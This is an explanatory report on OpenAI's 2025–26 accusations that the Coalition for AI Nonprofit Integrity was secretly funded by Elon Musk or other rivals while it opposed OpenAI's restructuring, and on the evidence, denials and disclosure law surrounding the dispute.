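# OpenAI's accusations that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity was secretly funded by rivals

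## The fight over OpenAI's structure and the group that joined it

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) is a small California nonprofit corporation founded in January 2025 to oppose a change in the corporate structure of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. During 2025, OpenAI alleged that CANI might be a front group, an organisation that presents itself as independent but is secretly funded or directed by someone else. OpenAI mainly suspected Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival company, but it also raised the possibility that other competitors were involved. CANI denied taking Musk's money and named some of its funders, but reporting on the dispute has not produced a full list of its donors.

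The dispute is over whether Musk funded CANI, whether another competitor did, and whether CANI was open about who funded it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. All three arose from a much larger fight over who would control OpenAI and who would profit from it.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. Donations funded it at first. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) reported that these came to $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk.

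Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI came to want. In 2019, estimating that it would need around $10 billion, it created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could take profits only up to a cap, and the nonprofit was to receive any profits beyond that.

By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace this arrangement. It argued that it now needed much larger sums, which investors would supply only in return for conventional shares. On 27 December it announced a plan to turn the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, one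 of several groups that criticised the plan, said the intended result was an ordinary public benefit corporation and an entirely separate philanthropic nonprofit.

The plan mattered to the public because the nonprofit would lose its power over the company and would exchange its claim on profits above the cap for a shareholding whose size had not yet been set. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

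OpenAI could not make the change alone, because the law treats a nonprofit's assets as belonging to its charitable purpose, which two state officials protect. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, when OpenAI's intentions were known only from news reports.

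California claims authority over OpenAI because OpenAI operates there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites a state law that makes the office primarily responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. Attorney General Rob Bonta was investigating by the winter of 2024–25. The Markup (2025) reported that his office had asked OpenAI how it meant to move assets out of the nonprofit. In the letter, sent in December 2024, a deputy quoted OpenAI's articles of incorporation, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

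OpenAI gave way on control on 5 May 2025, announcing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would stay in charge of the new public benefit corporation. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Months of bargaining over the details followed. On 27 October 2025, Bonta signed an agreement not to object. The next day, Jennings announced a similar statement and OpenAI declared the restructuring complete.

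Under the final terms, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can remove them. Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when deciding safety and security questions. The terms also remove the profit cap. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%.

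### Musk's part in it

Musk was the plan's richest opponent and the one with the clearest commercial interest in stopping it. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and he and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, both sought to run it. Musk later stopped funding it, and in 2023 he launched xAI, a direct competitor. He sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, accusing them of betraying a shared commitment to keep it a nonprofit. In February 2025 he led investors who offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but its board refused the offer.

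The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and his deputy Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not have sole control. On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims.

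The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit for suing and did not rule on Musk's accusations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge indicated that the appeal would be difficult, Fortune (2026) reported, because the deadline for suing was a question of fact and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

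The lawsuit mattered to CANI well before the trial because it gave OpenAI a legal route to the records of groups it suspected of working with Musk. During discovery, the stage of a federal case when each side demands relevant documents and testimony, a party can also seek them from people outside the case. Not everyone with doubts about the restructuring wanted to be Musk's ally. Bonta, for example, kept his distance from Musk and declined to join his legal action.

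### CANI and its bill

CANI incorporated within about five weeks of OpenAI's December announcement. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) gave the first substantial account of the group, naming Jeffrey Mark Gardner as its president and Becky Warren as its spokesperson. State filings listed Joel Aurora, of the prominent law firm Nielsen Merksamer Parrinello Gross & Leoni, as its agent, the person designated to receive legal papers on its behalf. That listing did not show who was funding CANI.

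Warren called the coalition a "grassroots" organisation. She told Politico its principle was that an organisation founded to build human-level AI for everyone's good "should remain true to that mission". On its website, the coalition called for OpenAI's assets to serve nonprofit purposes. Warren also pointed to support from well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. Their support is evidence that the cause had backers with no obvious tie to Musk, but not of who financed the group.

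CANI's main project in early 2025 was AB 501, a bill in the California legislature. CANI was the bill's sponsor, which in Sacramento means an outside group that promotes a bill while a legislator introduces and carries it as its author. The author was Diane Papan, a Democratic state Assembly member from San Mateo.

The bill changed its subject twice in under two months. Papan introduced it on 10 February 2025, according to the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA AB501*. The summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 501* show that it began as a minor proposal, unrelated to OpenAI, about how many people must sign the founding papers of one kind of nonprofit. On 24 March, Papan replaced the original wording with a ban on conversions.

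That version did not name OpenAI. It defined a "startup venture capital nonprofit" as a charitable corporation that met certain conditions, including combined revenue of at least $100 million over any five-year period. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported that the definition would cover OpenAI. The bill would have barred such a nonprofit from converting into any wholly or partly for-profit form and from transferring assets worth more than $100 million to an acquiring entity in a single transaction. It would have required the attorney general to enforce both prohibitions. If the ban had passed, Bonta would have had far less room to negotiate the kind of settlement he reached in October.

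It lasted ten days. On 3 April, before any committee had held a hearing on the ban, Papan amended the bill again, and this time it dealt only with liens on aircraft: the claims that a repairer or hangar owner can hold over a plane until the owner pays. She made the change without announcing it, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) observed. (Politico dated the rewrite to March and treated the ban as the bill's initial form, which runs the separate steps together.)

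Papan said the subject had proved too complicated to handle quickly. Her district director, David Burruto, told KQED that "additional time and resources to vet it and gather input were necessary". Supporters of the bill doubted that this was the whole explanation. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who had signed a petition for AB 501 along with Russell, LeCun and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, told KQED that he suspected lobbying. In *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, Marcus also passed on a rumour that Altman had telephoned Papan beforehand. He presented it only as a rumour, and Burruto's statement does not support it. Each side therefore suspected the other of hidden influence some weeks before OpenAI's questions about CANI became public.

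Papan never restored the ban. AB 501 remained a bill about aircraft until January 2026, when it was amended again to deal with false liens and lawsuits. It became law on 27 September 2026 with no provision on nonprofit conversions. Politico reported OpenAI's letter to CANI four weeks after the bill had stopped being a threat to the company.

### EyesOnOpenAI, a different coalition

CANI is easy to confuse with EyesOnOpenAI, a larger alliance that was pressing Bonta in the same months. On 9 April 2025, six days after Papan dropped the ban, more than 50 California organisations petitioned him to step in. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* named more than a dozen signatories, including The California Endowment, Omidyar Network, the Teamsters' state political council and the civic group LatinoProsperity. CANI is not among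 those named, and Politico described the nonprofit and labour petitioners as separate from it.

CANI's bill would have forbidden a conversion outright, while the petitioners asked Bonta to halt one until he had determined the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to give that value to independent charities. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED that the petitioners' coalition wanted a proper accounting for the assets and an independent charity at the end, and did not oppose nonprofits becoming companies as such. The model was the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s, which had endowed at least one of the foundations that signed the petition.

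OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated 15 May, praised the work of civic leaders but maintained that this group's petition rested on "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. OpenAI still subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics later in the year.

EyesOnOpenAI remained active after the restructuring. In the Economic Security Project's May 2026 press release, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it described itself as more than 60 groups and asked Bonta to reopen his agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial. It also said it was among the driving forces behind OpenAI's decision to leave the nonprofit in control. OpenAI's mention of "civic leaders" gives that claim some support, though the two attorneys general held the legal power and probably had more influence.

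### The dispute with CANI in outline

- **About 1 May 2025:** Politico reports a letter in which a lawyer for OpenAI asks CANI who funds it and whether it has links to Musk.
- **2025, during discovery in Musk's lawsuit:** OpenAI tries to obtain information from CANI by subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony.
- **7 July 2025:** OpenAI files a complaint about CANI with the California Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the state's rules on disclosing campaign and lobbying money.
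- **August 2025:** OpenAI's subpoenas reach other nonprofit critics of the restructuring.
- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI completes the restructuring.

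## OpenAI's case that CANI was hiding its backers

OpenAI's suspicion of CANI grew out of its fight with Musk. In counterclaims filed on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused him of "continued attacks" culminating in a "fake takeover bid", his offer that February for control of the company. It asked the court to order him to stop. A year later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk.

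CANI looked odd to OpenAI, which was in the middle of that fight. It was a new corporation that had appeared within weeks of the restructuring plan, had sponsored a bill that could have stopped the plan, and had not published a list of its funders. Musk had the money and the motive to back such a group secretly. OpenAI's strongest argument was that people who try to change state law should disclose who pays them, especially when the payer might profit from the change. That argument did not require proof that Musk was behind CANI. Each of OpenAI's clues is evidence of a hidden sponsor only if it would be less likely without one.

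### O'Leary's letter

The first step was a letter to CANI from Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI and a former chief of staff to California Governor Gavin Newsom. OpenAI later hired her to lead its global policy work, according to *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*, an announcement by her former firm, Jenner & Block. Politico, which obtained the letter, quoted her as writing that Musk had "engaged in a coordinated campaign via bad-faith tactics" for his own benefit. She said she was writing because some of the coalition's public statements "echo themes and language" from his campaign. She asked for a meeting with the coalition and its president, Jeffrey Mark Gardner, and for the names of its funding sources. She also asked whether it was affiliated or coordinated with Musk's efforts or with "any other individuals or organizations".

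O'Leary asked a question without claiming to know the answer, and the question extended beyond Musk from the start. Politico found no definite sign of a link between CANI and Musk apart from OpenAI's suggestions.

The resemblance she described was real. Musk argued in court that OpenAI was abandoning its founding mission, and CANI argued much the same in public, but so did many others. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had asked Attorney General Bonta to review OpenAI's nonprofit status early in 2024, before Musk first sued. After he sued, it wrote to Bonta again and drew openly on his complaint, as its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* explains. Because Musk's court filings are public, a critic's language can come to resemble his without any contact between them.

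Other critics made similar arguments in April 2025. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from California foundations, unions and nonprofits, accused OpenAI of allowing charitable assets "to be diverted for private profit". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, based its case on the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. All these critics, including Musk, relied on the same founding document and charity law, so their arguments were bound to overlap considerably.

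OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the overlap. In its letter to Bonta two weeks after Politico's report, OpenAI argued that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". If the resemblance extends to a coalition of more than 50 organisations as well as to CANI, it does little to show which of them, if any, had a hidden sponsor. Distinctive wording or a mistake that appeared in both CANI's papers and Musk's would be better evidence. O'Leary did mention "language" as well as themes, but Politico quoted no matching passages.

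The March version of CANI's bill limited the transfer of assets to an acquirer, which on its face would have obstructed Musk's own bid as well as the restructuring. That is some evidence against Musk being the bill's sponsor. OpenAI could reply that this proves little, because it regarded the bid as a sham.

### A new group with a prominent law firm

In October 2025, Kwon defended OpenAI's demands for documents from its critics in posts that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon wrote that some of the organisations campaigning against the restructuring were "suddenly newly formed", which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. His example was the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, but the description fits CANI too.

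However, CANI existed to oppose OpenAI's plan, so it would have been new in early 2025 with or without a secret backer. Its speed is a little more informative. Within three months of OpenAI's announcement, the coalition had incorporated and found a legislator to carry a detailed ban, so somebody involved probably knew how the California legislature works.

CANI's use of the law firm Nielsen Merksamer, which Politico described as "high-powered", is better evidence. Few groups that call themselves grassroots start with such a firm, which suggests that CANI had either money or a well-placed friend early on. But a political law firm is an ordinary choice for anyone trying to pass a bill, and lawyers sometimes reduce their fees for causes they like. Many donors could have paid the firm's fees, so its involvement is relevant to whether CANI had substantial backing, but hardly at all to whether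 the backer was Musk.

### The attempt to subpoena CANI

Some time before July 2025, OpenAI tried to subpoena CANI for information about its funding and any connections to Musk, as Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reported. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI allowed it to seek the subpoena. OpenAI defended itself partly by arguing that Musk was attacking the company for commercial advantage, and evidence that he was secretly paying for a campaign against its restructuring would have supported that argument.

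Accounts differ on how far the attempt got. Newsmax wrote only that OpenAI "tried", whereas Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, counted CANI among at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving subpoenas. Both accounts can be right if CANI received a subpoena but did not provide the information OpenAI sought. In September, O'Leary was still complaining that OpenAI's critics would not reveal who funded them, which suggests that OpenAI had not obtained that information.

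OpenAI probably wanted similar information from CANI to what it demanded from Encode, another small nonprofit critic. Kwon published the nine requests OpenAI made to Encode. The first four concern Musk's possible part in Encode's founding, activities, communications and finances, and two of these also cover Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The fifth is for documents showing all of Encode's funders, with the amount and date of each contribution. The sixth is for everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance or any change to it. Field reported that OpenAI also asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for all its documents and communications about AB 501. As the bill's sponsor, CANI would have had far more of those.

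OpenAI asked for all of the group's funders, which went well beyond asking about Musk. A group with no Musk money could say so in a sentence. A complete donor list would reveal any other competitor behind the group, but it would also expose supporters with no connection to the AI industry. US law gives associations some protection against disclosing their supporters, and thezvi, in a self-described amateur analysis, thought that this "associational privilege" applied to the funding request. A group might therefore refuse on principle or on its lawyers' advice, whoever its donors were, so OpenAI's failure to get the records is not evidence of what they contain.

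### The complaint to the state regulator

On 7 July 2025 OpenAI took its suspicions to the FPPC. "OpenAI believes CANI has committed multiple violations of the Political Reform Act," O'Leary wrote, in a passage that Newsmax quoted, and she asked the commission to investigate immediately. Three days later CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, said that the coalition had not yet received the complaint, according to BlockBeats' *OpenAI is accused of having ties to Musk and violating lobbying rules*. (The headline has the parties the wrong way round: OpenAI was the accuser.)

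California's Political Reform Act requires lobbying and campaign spending to be disclosed in public reports. Newsmax and BlockBeats reported the kind of violation OpenAI alleged but not which sections of the act it cited, so their accounts don't establish the precise legal duty at issue.

OpenAI's strongest allegation was that CANI had failed to report payments for lobbying on AB 501. It was also the easiest for the commission to test, because the commission could compare CANI's spending with its filings. If the law required CANI to report a payment, omitting it would be a violation whether or not the money came from Musk, so proving a violation would not reveal the donor.

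OpenAI was more tentative about CANI's leadership, alleging only that the person in charge was "potentially" fictitious, according to BlockBeats' summary. Newsmax wrote that OpenAI accused CANI of "hidden ties" to Musk, while BlockBeats wrote that OpenAI was again raising questions about the relationship. BlockBeats' milder version fits better with O'Leary's letter, in which she asked about a link without asserting one.

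A complaint to the FPPC carries no official judgment. According to the FPPC's *2025 Annual Report*, enforcement staff investigate only when they have "sufficient information to believe that a violation of the Act has occurred", and they can close a complaint with a letter finding no violation. OpenAI's complaint came three months after AB 501 became a bill about aircraft liens, so it could no longer affect the ban. It could still hold CANI to account for the earlier lobbying or discourage another attempt.

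OpenAI raised CANI's name again over proposed California ballot measures on AI. By early 2026 the coalition was behind one such measure, filed by Poornima Ramarao, whose son, Suchir Balaji, was an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. An East Bay man, Oldham, filed his own AI measures the same day. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the FPPC to investigate Oldham's connections in the tech industry and also questioned whether he was connected to CANI. Oldham said that he had never heard of the group and had written his proposals without lawyers or consultants, using chatbots for help with the legal details. The shared filing date is weak evidence of coordination, since people aiming for the same ballot work to the same deadlines.

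### The president and the house

OpenAI's doubts about CANI's leadership centred on Gardner. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* quoted the company as calling him a "prop" meant to "hide the true identity" of one of its opponents. Gizmodo described him as an instructor for the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. He was an unexpected president for a group trying to block one of the country's largest corporate restructurings, and it was not foolish of OpenAI to ask who had put him there.

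However, CANI did not invent its president. Gardner spoke to the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, for its September 2025 article on OpenAI's critics. He could still be a figurehead. Evidence about who instructed CANI's lawyers and spokesperson would show whether he ran the coalition. His occupation doesn't show whether he did, because many small nonprofits have presidents who earn their living elsewhere.

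The most direct clue to Musk was that Gardner's home belongs to a company named Tesla Place, LLC, and Musk runs the carmaker Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, told The Standard that they had named the company after the street, which "used to be called Tesla Street", and added, "Elon doesn't know anything about it." Their reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Gizmodo attributed the explanation to Gardner instead and described the street as one where he used to live. The Decoder's version is more reliable because it quotes the owners directly, but in both versions the name comes from a street.

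The owners' account is specific, and old maps or city records could confirm it. Even without their answer, the inference was weak. Tesla was a famous inventor's surname long before it was a car brand, and a billionaire hiding his role in a campaign would be unlikely to house its president through a company with the same name as his best-known business. The clue now has no value as evidence, and OpenAI's reported case contains no other concrete link between CANI and Musk.

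### Money from other competitors

By September O'Leary had broadened her argument. She told the Standard that OpenAI wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and wanted to know whether the funders "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", which she said were "worth billions of dollars" in this case. She also said the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

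The argument makes financial sense. Part of the SoftBank funding round depended on the restructuring, so a delay would have hurt OpenAI and helped its rivals. Someone with a $1 billion stake in a rival would recover a $1 million donation if the campaign raised the value of that stake by 0.1 per cent. One competitor, Meta, had openly asked Bonta in December 2024 to block the conversion.

Al-Sibai, in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, drew on the Standard's reporting to list the possible suspects as Musk, Zuckerberg and "potentially even" the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, who both invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. O'Leary's quoted words include none of these names. In their accounts of the July complaint, Newsmax and BlockBeats mentioned Musk and no other rival, so those accounts do not support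 a claim that OpenAI named Anthropic to the FPPC. Al-Sibai's list includes investors in Anthropic but not the company, and a donation from an investor would not mean that Anthropic itself had paid.

Other OpenAI representatives were just as general. One told a group of nonprofits on a call that they were "funded by our competitors" and asked the competitors to "reveal themselves", Gizmodo reported. In October Kwon wrote that OpenAI still wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI", according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

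This suspicion could be correct even if Musk never gave CANI any money. The explanation of the Tesla Place name does not address it, and neither does Warren's denial in May, which concerned only Musk. But it is hard to rule out partly because it is so vague. None of OpenAI's reported clues connects CANI to a particular competitor other than Musk, so the argument rests on motive and on the gaps in CANI's disclosure. Many wealthy technology donors own shares in AI companies, so one of them could be among the funders of almost any group in this field without having given for commercial reasons. The Omidyar Network, Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, had signed the foundations' petition to Bonta under its own name. A funder's stake in a rival is a conflict of interest that the public may well want to know about, but a group is a front only if its backing is also concealed.

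## CANI's denials and what is known about its money

CANI answered OpenAI's question about Musk through the press. After Politico first reported O'Leary's letter, CANI spokesperson Becky Warren told the outlet by email that the coalition "is not funded by Elon Musk". She added that "this is not a Musk group" and that OpenAI was "doing whatever they can to distract". Musk did not immediately reply to Politico's questions.

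Warren described CANI as grassroots and named two of its funders: the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who has spoken in favour of protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and the family of the OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji, who died in November 2024. Police reportedly found that Balaji died by suicide, but his family says he was murdered.

Both had their own reasons to give. Lessig had publicly backed AB 501, and the Balajis' late son had blown the whistle on OpenAI. The family has publicly appealed to Musk to investigate the death further, and he has questioned whether Balaji killed himself. This is the closest connection between Musk and either named funder, but nothing in the reporting suggests that his money reached CANI through the family.

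### How far the denial reaches

Warren's statement about Musk was unequivocal, which made it risky if false. OpenAI was already fighting Musk in court and could demand his records without CANI's help, a point Thezvi made about a similar OpenAI request to Encode. A spokesperson who knew of a secret Musk donation would have had good reason to be vaguer, so the denial carries some weight. But Warren was an interested party and may not have known every donor.

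Warren's denial, made in the spring of 2025, was in the present tense and covered only Musk himself. She did not mention his companies or donations through an intermediary, although "not a Musk group" would be misleading if either had paid for the campaign. O'Leary had also asked about "any other individuals or organizations", but Warren's reported answer did not address other competitors.

She also did not give a complete list of funders. Politico wrote that CANI's funders "included" Lessig, and Tech Report wrote that nonprofits, researchers and consumer advocates had founded the group and that its money came from various sources. That implies more backers than Lessig and one family, but neither outlet names the others.

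The undisclosed amounts matter as much as the undisclosed names. If Lessig and the Balajis paid most of CANI's bills, its other donors are of little interest, but if they gave only a few hundred dollars each, almost nothing is known about who paid for the campaign. The claim that CANI is "grassroots" is also hard to check because Warren didn't say how many members or small donors it has. Gizmodo reported that Gardner, CANI's president, lives in New York, which is a little surprising for a grassroots group working on a California bill. However, OpenAI's mission concerns everyone, so its critics need not be local.

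### What the public records can show

CANI's incorporation papers are the least useful record for tracing its money. California requires a new nonprofit corporation to give its name, purpose and agent, and later to list its officers, but not to disclose who funds it.

Lobbying reports are more helpful, but they usually cover only spending. A group that hires a lobbying firm in California must report each quarter what it paid and which bills it tried to influence. A group that hires no lobbyist must still report if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing legislation directly. Neither usually has to name its donors.

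The rules are stricter for what the FPPC's regulations call a lobbying coalition, a group of at least ten people or organisations that exists mainly to influence legislation or state agencies and whose members pay to share the cost of a lobbyist or lobbying firm. Such a group has to itemise its members' payments. CANI is not necessarily a lobbying coalition just because it has "coalition" in its name. A corporation with four large donors would not meet the definition, but one with a dozen organisations splitting a lobbyist's fees probably would, and its reports should then identify them.

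OpenAI complained that CANI had failed to report its lobbying payments. A missing report could indicate a violation, but CANI might also have spent too little on lobbying to owe one, since not all legal work by its law firm, Nielsen Merksamer, would count as lobbying. To determine which, the FPPC would need the firm's invoices and a description of the work.

Another possible source is Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt groups file with the federal government. Politico noted in May 2025 that CANI was too new to have disclosed its funding in tax documents. If it keeps calendar-year accounts, its 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in November with the usual extension. News reports on the dispute have not cited a Form 990 from CANI.

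A full return would show CANI's total contributions, its officers' pay and its largest contractors, but the public copy would omit donors' names. A total of a few tens of thousands of dollars would fit Warren's account, while several million would make it very unlikely that the two named funders had supplied most of it. A group that normally takes in $50,000 or less can instead file a short electronic notice with no financial accounts.

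Donors' tax returns can sometimes show who gave. A private foundation must list its grants publicly, so a gift to CANI from Musk's foundation or another billionaire's should appear in that foundation's return. A personal cheque would not appear there. If a gift came through a donor-advised fund, which is a type of charitable account, the fund's sponsor would report the grant under its own name and need not identify the person who recommended it.

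### The ballot initiative and its money

Campaign records are the most revealing, because California publishes the names of people who pay for ballot measures. According to a guide from Alliance for Justice (2020), an association of advocacy groups, the Political Reform Act requires anyone who raises or spends above a certain amount on state elections to register and report periodically. Some advertisements must also state who paid for them. The state's online database lists each contribution of $100 or more.

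CANI entered this more open system at the end of 2025. On 1 December Poornima Ramarao, Balaji's mother, filed proposed initiative 25-0032, later amended as 25-0032A1. Ballotpedia (2025), an online encyclopaedia of American elections, listed both Ramarao and CANI as having filed it.

The proposal went further than AB 501 had. As Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* sets out, it would have created a Charitable Research Oversight Board inside the state's Department of Justice. The board would oversee any organisation that met four conditions:

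- it is, or once was, a nonprofit corporation;
- its founding or related documents give its mission as scientific or technological research for the public good;
- its assets exceed $1 billion;
- it carries out such research or has controlled entities that do.

The board would have seven to nine members, including a Nobel laureate, two tenured professors and up to two former employees of an organisation it oversaw. Three more seats would go to people who had written proposals for how such organisations could best fulfil their missions, or to their representatives. The measure would also attach a "charitable encumbrance" to the organisation's assets, requiring anyone who held them to use them for their original charitable purpose. The board could reverse a conversion to a for-profit, including one made since 1 January 2024.

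That date would have allowed the measure to cover OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring. The first condition would have exempted xAI and Anthropic, which began as companies, so a donor with shares in either could have profited from the measure without that company being subject to it. This strengthens the argument for knowing who paid. But the encumbrance would have stayed with the assets under a new owner, so a rival hoping to buy OpenAI's technology and use it freely would have had little reason to write that clause.

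According to Ballotpedia, the campaign published an open letter seeking funds from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and others. A group that Musk was already secretly funding would have had less need to ask him publicly, though it could have done so as cover. The letter also shows that the campaign was willing in principle to take his money, so Warren's denial in May does not rule out later funding from him.

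There is no sign that a billionaire responded with a large donation. FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* lists the top contributors to committees that had raised at least $1 million for measures that had not yet qualified for the ballot. CANI's is not among the five measures listed. The list would not show a smaller committee's donors, so CANI's campaign may have raised hundreds of thousands of dollars or almost nothing. Reporting on the initiative has not named any contributor or given a total.

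Less than $1 million would not have paid for much of a signature drive. The measure needed 546,651 valid signatures, and counties had to finish verifying them by 25 June 2026. Collecting that many typically costs millions of dollars, according to SFist's report on Oldham's AI measures. Ballotpedia lists CANI's initiative as pending official review and records no step after the filing on 1 December 2025. Neither that entry nor the FPPC's list shows the measure qualifying for the November ballot.

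CANI's shortage of money is modest evidence that it had no wealthy patron. Someone willing to spend freely on stopping OpenAI could have paid for the whole signature drive, and the measure offered such a donor more than AB 501 had. But California would have published that person's name, so a donor who cared most about secrecy would not have funded the initiative, even if they had paid for CANI's earlier work.

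### No known ruling from the FPPC

OpenAI's July 2025 complaint to the FPPC, a five-member nonpartisan commission, has no publicly known outcome. No ruling that CANI broke the lobbying rules has come to light, and neither has a letter clearing it. The commission may have closed the matter quietly or may still be considering it. The lack of a known decision neither proves OpenAI's allegation of "multiple violations" nor clears CANI.

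### Whether CANI should name its donors

The US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) supports OpenAI's argument that people who try to change the law should disclose who pays them. The court upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law, reasoning that Congress was entitled to know who was putting up the money. CANI took its case first to legislators and then to voters, and OpenAI's argument applies to both efforts.

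OpenAI's executives made the same case about its other critics. In posts that thezvi reproduced, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's work on Musk's lawsuit and on a state AI safety bill, since Encode had publicly linked itself to both. If the group had no relevant information, he added, it could "simply respond that way". CANI had linked itself to AB 501 even more directly, as the bill's sponsor. It had also chosen which funders to name. Those it named, a sympathetic professor and a bereaved family, make a good impression, but a reader cannot tell whether the donors it left out would have made a worse one.

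The argument for privacy is also old. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down California's rule that charities must give the attorney general the names of their major donors. Thezvi cited that case against one of OpenAI's demands to Encode. Donors to a small critic of OpenAI are in far less danger than NAACP members were in 1950s Alabama, but many people who know enough about AI to support such a group work in the industry or hope to, and being named could hurt their careers.

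Oldham's case gives that worry some substance. After he filed his measures, OpenAI looked into his background. His stepsister was a senior Anthropic employee, and his mother had once invested with Guy Ravine, an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case to OpenAI. Oldham replied that he and his stepsister had not been close for 20 years and that he had met Ravine only a few times, a decade earlier. He withdrew both measures in late February 2026, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". Anthropic, which also opposed the measures, denied any part in them and objected to what it said looked like "a personal attack on one of our employees".

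OpenAI could fairly answer that the family ties were real and that voters might want to know about them. But a prospective donor to CANI could read that story and reasonably decide to stay anonymous.

These legal precedents limit what a government or a court can force a group to reveal, but CANI can still ask its larger donors for permission to name them. The case for naming donors is strongest for anyone who gave a large share of the budget or holds a stake in an AI company, and weak for someone who gave $50. Disclosure to the public is also easier to justify than disclosure to OpenAI alone, because a company that obtains a critic's donor list through a lawsuit can use it privately. SFist's description of CANI as "anonymous" goes too far, since the group has a named president, a spokesperson and two acknowledged funders, but CANI did not disclose the information that would have answered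 OpenAI's accusation.

### OpenAI's own coalition

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in 2026 over the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a child-safety campaign. Futurism reported that organisers from outside groups, whose endorsements made the coalition look like a broad popular movement, said nobody had told them before they signed on that OpenAI had founded, funded and directed it. At least two organisations withdrew after learning of OpenAI's role. One anonymous organiser did not accuse the coalition of "outright lying" but called its emails "pretty misleading".

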